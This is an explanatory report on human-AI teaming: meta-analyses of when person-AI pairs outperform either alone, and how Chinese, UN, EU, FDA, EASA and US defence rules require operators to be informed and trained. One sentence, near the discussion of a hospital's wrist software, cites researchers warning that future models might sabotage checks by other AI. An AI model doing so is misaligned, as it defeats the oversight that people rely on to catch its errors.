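*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used "augmentation" for cases where a person and an AI together did better than the person alone, and "synergy" for cases where the pair did better than either alone. The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents search for new experiments on generative AI, read them and update the results. The table shows the *AutoAnalysis* results as of 26 October 2026. Effect sizes are Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the spread between individual results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

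| | Vaccaro and colleagues | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better one alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

An effect of 0.53 means that the average pair did better than about 70% of people working alone. Many product trials compare the pair only with people working alone, and a pair with a good AI can do better even if the operator adds nothing. In the meal experiment, people without the AI were right 46% of the time, people with explanations 74%, and the AI alone 75%.

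The second comparison in *AutoAnalysis* uses far less evidence because only 54 experiments, with 171 effect sizes, also measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still statistically significant.

Results varied greatly between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did better than the person alone by 0.46 when the person was stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with Cabrera and colleagues' experiments. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

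Pairs also showed negative synergy when they chose between fixed options (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, synergy was positive (+0.19) but not clearly different from zero. Neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly affected synergy. In *AutoAnalysis*, synergy was greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so this result is worth following up but not yet established.

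The AI agents used in the automated method may overlook papers or misread experiments, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in another 30 papers. But two AI systems can make the same mistake, and *AutoAnalysis* is a preprint that other researchers have not yet checked. Smaller experiments also showed larger gains over people working alone, a pattern that can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

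Both analyses may underestimate what trained operators can do, because they mostly cover people who had no chance to learn where the AI fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Where people got both explanations and feedback, the estimate for synergy was +0.30, but the interval included zero. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31. None of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, so something else may explain the difference.

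A person and a model can perform better together than either does separately. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who ordered stock with a language model's recommendations scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for whichever of the two did better without the other. All three arrangements also used a conventional ordering algorithm.

### What if the model is better than its operator?

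On the hotel reviews, the AI with people paid to check it got four fewer answers right per 100 than the AI alone. Results like these give an employer a good reason to reduce human intervention. The nurse's hospital has the same reason, because she introduced more errors than she corrected. It could let her overrule the model only on children, or stop assigning her adult cases.

Operators may also be worse at correcting a model that performs much better than they do. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) examined seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger algorithm discourages people from correcting its errors. They also concluded that, despite automation bias, a person and an AI can together outperform either one alone if they tend to make different mistakes.

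A weaker judge can therefore be worth consulting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly suspect 1% of healthy people. If only one is consulted and reports the disease, the chance that the patient has it is about 7%. If both report it independently, the chance is about 83%, which may be enough to start treatment. The doctor has to judge before she sees the AI's output, because otherwise her agreement adds much less.

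Giving people only the cases on which the model is weak can also improve accuracy. In the fact-checking study, the AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences and individual people on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences (about 15%) where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right on 60.5%, while a majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the AI's evidence raised it to 91.3%.

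Rare failures are a reason to be careful with averages. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that formulas usually predict better than experts, but he made an exception for what he called "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning can make a better prediction. An experiment with 30 cases has only a 3% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 1,000, so the meta-analyses provide little evidence on such failures. Interventions that cause 20 minor errors for every disaster they prevent are worthwhile if a disaster is more than 20 times as bad as a minor error. But this justifies keeping an operator only if she would notice the disaster, and people are poor at spotting rare events. An employer who keeps her for this reason should plant failures to test whether she notices them.

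A model's advantage may also disappear or reverse when conditions change, and the hospital measured it only on last year's patients and scanners. Staff may not notice the change if they have not judged a wrist without the software for a year. The hospital could have staff judge a small random sample of cases without the software each month and compare their results with the model's. This would also show when the model has improved enough to take over more cases. Jain and colleagues, writing about supervising advanced AI, add that people will still have to say what they want from such systems, and that future models might sabotage checks by other AI.

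Responsibility is harder to settle by experiment. If law or ethics requires a person to make the decision, using the AI alone is not an option, so the fair comparison is between the person with the AI and the person without it. Most pairs do well on that comparison. But holding an operator responsible doesn't give her the time or evidence to find errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) advises deciding when to accept an AI's recommendation automatically and when a person must review it. The nurse can answer for how she examined a child's wrist. If the hospital discharges adults on the model's output alone, the managers who saw the test results and approved this should answer for it.

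## What do laws and standards require operators to be told and taught?

Depending on the product and the country, a hospital may have to train the nurses who use its software and show that they understood. Nearly all the rules below require manufacturers to disclose a system's limits to someone. Fewer require anyone to train the operator, and hardly any require testing the operator's understanding.

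| Rule | Who informs or trains whom | Must each operator pass a test? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: GB 47955-2026, driver assistance | Manufacturers inform drivers, who must complete training | The 2025 draft required no test | From 1 January 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 171, driver assistance | Manufacturers inform drivers | No | Since September 2024, in countries that apply it |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Suppliers and users of AI train their staff | No | Original text since February 2025 |
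| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26, high-risk systems | Suppliers inform organisations, which assign trained people | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medical devices | Manufacturers inform clinicians | No, though manufacturers often test a sample of users | Labelling rules already bind; guidance on AI is advice |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), machine learning | Developers inform crews and plan their training | Not in the guidance, but pilots take regular checks anyway | Guidance since 2024 |
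| US Defense Department, Directive 3000.09, weapons | Armed services train operators | No common test | Version of January 2023 |

### China's training requirement for drivers

China's new standard covers systems that steer a car and control its speed while the driver supervises. Its three tiers are systems that keep to one lane, systems that also change lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route. According to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), 70% of new passenger cars in China have had one of these systems since the start of 2026, so the training requirement will reach a large share of ordinary drivers.

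徐 (2026) reports in the People's Daily Online article *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* that drivers must read the instructions and complete training before using a combined driver-assistance system. They must also regularly confirm that they have read and understood the instructions. While the system is on, they must hold the wheel, watch the road and respond to its warnings.

How a car could enforce this appears in the draft that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology completed in September 2025, 工业和信息化部's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025). The final standard may differ in the details. Under the draft, the check would work as follows:

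1. Each time someone starts the car, it identifies her by biometrics, such as her face, or by an account and password, and checks whether she has completed the training.
2. It also checks that she has confirmed reading and understanding the instructions. She can do this only while the car is stationary, and the confirmation must take at least two separate actions, so that she cannot give it with one accidental tap.
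3. The confirmation lasts no more than 30 days.
4. If the training or the confirmation is missing, the assistance does not switch on.
5. When she first activates the assistance on a trip, or earlier, the screen reminds her that she must keep doing her part of the driving.

The chapter on informing users did not specify how long the training had to be, what it had to teach or how to tell whether it had worked. Inspectors would check compliance by reading the manufacturer's documents and by confirming on the road that the car refused to activate the system for an untrained driver. The road test would not show whether the training was effective.

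A password identifies an account, which a family may share. The ministry's draft addressed this by having manufacturers warn owners of the risk, for example by reminding them to log out before handing over the car. Biometrics would be harder to bypass. Neither method shows that the driver remembers the lesson. Someone who drives twice a day makes about 60 trips between confirmations, and confirming takes two button presses.

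The draft also contained a penalty for inattention. Above 10 km/h, the car would monitor the driver's hands and eyes. It would disable the assistance for at least 30 minutes if she received three escalated warnings within half an hour, or if she once failed to respond and the car had to bring itself to a stop. The car would then prompt her to reread the instructions. A version from April 2026 kept the training, the monitoring and a ban on reactivation for a set time, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026).

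This lockout probably has a better chance of changing behaviour than the monthly confirmation, because it responds to what the driver does. But some drivers in the Volvo experiments crashed while looking at the obstacle, and a lockout based on monitoring drivers' hands and eyes would not have locked them out.

### What Chinese drivers must learn about the limits

The draft listed 14 subjects for the instructions, including the driver's responsibility, the system's capabilities and limitations, its operating conditions, the meaning of each warning and what to do after a crash. Manufacturers had to publish the instructions, for example on a website or the car's screen, in language an ordinary user could follow.

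Manufacturers had to know much more than this. An annex to the draft listed conditions they had to cover when testing route-following systems for dangerous behaviour, including fog, low sun, faded lane markings, overturned vehicles, boxes that have fallen onto the road, and people riding electric bikes in rain capes. A driver could learn from the test results where the error regions are, but the manufacturer would give those results to the inspectors. The instructions needed only to cover "capabilities and limitations" in general, so a manufacturer could comply with a sentence about poor visibility and leave out the specific conditions tested.

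The requirements left a similar gap around operating conditions. Manufacturers had to give inspectors separate lists of the limits the car can and cannot detect, and argue that the undetectable ones would not make the system unsafe. The instructions had to describe the limits and the alert that sounds when the car detects that it is about to cross one, but did not have to identify which limits trigger the alert. A driver who reads that the system is unsuitable for thick fog, and that it warns her when conditions become unsuitable, will reasonably expect a warning in fog. If the car cannot measure fog, that expectation puts her in more danger than if she had read nothing about alerts.

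Advertising can undo careful instructions. A separate government guide, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, requires manufacturers to give true and complete information about a system's abilities and limits. It also forbids names and advertisements suggesting that a driver-assistance system can drive by itself. The American survey about system names supports this rule, at least as far as people's beliefs are concerned.

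Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court confirmed in five guiding cases in February that drivers stay legally responsible when using assisted driving. Responsibility gives drivers a reason to pay attention, but it was already public knowledge that they were supposed to. In October 2025, a Changan car on an expressway in Jiangxi failed to detect a broken-down trailer in its lane and hit it, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official investigation named over-reliance and distraction as the main causes, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. That finding doesn't establish whether the driver knew that the car could miss a stationary trailer. Better instructions might have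 helped if he didn't know; otherwise, monitoring drivers matters more.

### How the UN rules for driving compare

UN Regulation No. 171, which many countries outside the United States use to approve such cars, also requires cars to monitor the driver and manufacturers to provide information beyond the owner's manual. It does not require the car to check that the driver has completed a course. In its own comparison, reported in 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), the Chinese ministry describes the Chinese standard as more detailed on operating conditions, driver monitoring and user information. More detail does not necessarily make drivers safer, and the ministry's announcement cites no trial of the training.

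A second Chinese standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, covers cars that drive themselves under certain conditions, including some that still need a person ready to take over. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that this standard also goes further than the UN rules on notifying and training users. People in these cars need different training because they no longer have to watch for every failure, but must recognise a request to take over and respond in time.

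### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For the wrist software, the provider is the manufacturer and the deployer is the hospital. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and software for choosing job applicants. Cars are mainly covered by separate approval laws, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

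Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. These requirements come closer to a list of error regions than anything in the Chinese draft's chapter on instructions, and they would oblige the manufacturer to report any poor results it had on children. But the instructions are meant for the hospital, so a 60-page document that its IT department understands could comply even if the nurse never sees it.

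Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its outputs, overrule it and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention. Vicente and Matute found mixed results with general warnings, so there is little reason to expect much from awareness alone. A provider would better serve the article's aim by having a nurse, for example, record her own finding before seeing the system's output.

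The Act also has a safeguard for software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other features. With some exceptions for police and border control, nobody may act on a match until two trained people have separately confirmed it. This helps if one of them is careless, but it helps less with lookalikes, as in Robert Williams's case, because the same resemblance may fool both people.

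Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The Act does not specify how much training is enough or how a hospital should establish competence. Requiring authority is useful because people without it may have to take extra steps to overrule the machine, which discourages them from doing so.

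Article 4 is broader and weaker. Its original wording, which took effect in February 2025, requires providers and deployers to ensure, as best they can, that their staff have a "sufficient level of AI literacy", whatever the risk of the system. The European Commission says in its published Q&A on the article that employers need not measure what their staff know. An hour of training on how neural networks work could therefore count, although the nurse would not learn about growth plates from it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that it and the member states merely encourage such training. Employers should check the amended Act before relying on the 2025 wording.

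The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, also postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Commission had argued for a delay partly because the harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standards bodies, were late. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. They matter for training because an inspector can check very little against phrases such as "necessary competence".

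### Medicine and aviation

American law requires the labelling of a prescription device to contain what a clinician needs to use it safely. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA recommended that labelling for devices with learned components explain what the model does, what data it needs, how well it performed and its known limitations. It offered a model card as one possible format. In separate guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers who update a model under a plan agreed in advance tell users what has changed. Manufacturers do not have to follow FDA guidance and can propose another way of meeting the law.

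The FDA comes closest to requiring evidence of understanding in its 2016 guidance on human factors. If a mistake in using a device could cause serious harm, the FDA advises the manufacturer to test the finished interface on at least 15 people from each group of users, after giving them the same training that real users will get. Participants carry out critical tasks and answer questions about information they need to know. For the wrist software, the manufacturer could ask 15 nurses what they would do if it reported "no fracture" for a nine-year-old.

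Fifteen people are enough to reveal common misunderstandings. If one nurse in ten would misread the warning about children, the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. If one in 50 would, the chance is only about 26%. The test also evaluates the product, not the nurses who will later use it, so a hospital can buy software that passed and give it to a new nurse who has had no training.

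In aviation, EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist crews or share tasks with them. Developers should consider how the system will indicate the reliability of its outputs, and training should include what to do when the system signals low confidence or leaves its operating conditions. This pairing is sensible, since operators would gain little from a warning they had never practised responding to. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning its approach into formal specifications, which would give it more force.

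European airline pilots must already pass a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, under rules that were not written for machine learning. An examiner can add a failure of the learned component to that check and watch how the pilot responds. This would show only how pilots handle the failures that somebody thought to include. Aviation still has an advantage over hospitals and car makers, which would have to create such checks from scratch.

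### Weapons

US Directive 3000.09 requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to show the system's status clearly, and to give operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Because the interface only has to be understandable to trained operators, one that confuses newcomers can still comply if training would make it clear. The requirement's effectiveness therefore depends on the quality of the training.

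The directive also requires the armed services to train operators and commanders in a system's capabilities and limits, but it sets no common measure of whether they have understood. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had completed its training, so a certificate would not have shown that the course covered false alarms too lightly. Asking the crew to pick out misclassified aircraft in a simulator might have exposed the gap.

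The United Nations group of government experts on autonomous weapons has been negotiating a common text under a mandate that runs to the end of 2026. Its 2025 drafts included training for the people who use such weapons, as well as limits on targets, duration and area. The drafts do not bind any state, and the governments that set up the group were due to consider its work at a conference in November 2026. The limits would protect people more than the training would in situations where nobody knew the model would fail, because they apply even when the operator understands nothing about the software.

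### From proof of training to proof of understanding

An inspector can easily check whether a manual exists, whether it covers the required subjects and whether an employee attended a course. It is harder to check whether the employee understood the material, and harder still to check whether they act on it. A company can therefore meet most of these duties in full while its operators keep accepting wrong outputs. The duties are still useful, because without Article 13 or something like it, the hospital might never learn about the children, and no course could then teach the nurse about them.

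China could narrow the gap with little extra work, because its cars will already have to establish whether a driver is trained. While parked, the car could show the driver two questions, such as "Will this car always brake for a trailer standing in your lane?", instead of asking her to confirm that she has understood. With four possible answers to each question, a driver who guessed would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right. A wrong answer could bring up a short lesson on that limit. The questions would need to change every month, or drivers would learn the answers by position. They would still test drivers' knowledge rather than their behaviour.

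To find out whether the training prevents crashes, the ministry would need data from the road. The standard requires cars to record data while the assistance is on, and *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026) describes these records as a basis for investigating events afterwards. Comparing models before and after the rule would not isolate the effect of training, because the standard also changes the cars' monitoring and braking. Manufacturers could instead randomly assign buyers to the ordinary course or a longer one with simulated failures, then compare how often each group triggers a lockout, brakes late or crashes. Lockouts are likely to be much more common than crashes, so comparing them would give an answer sooner, but a driver who watches the road and still trusts the car too much would never trigger one.
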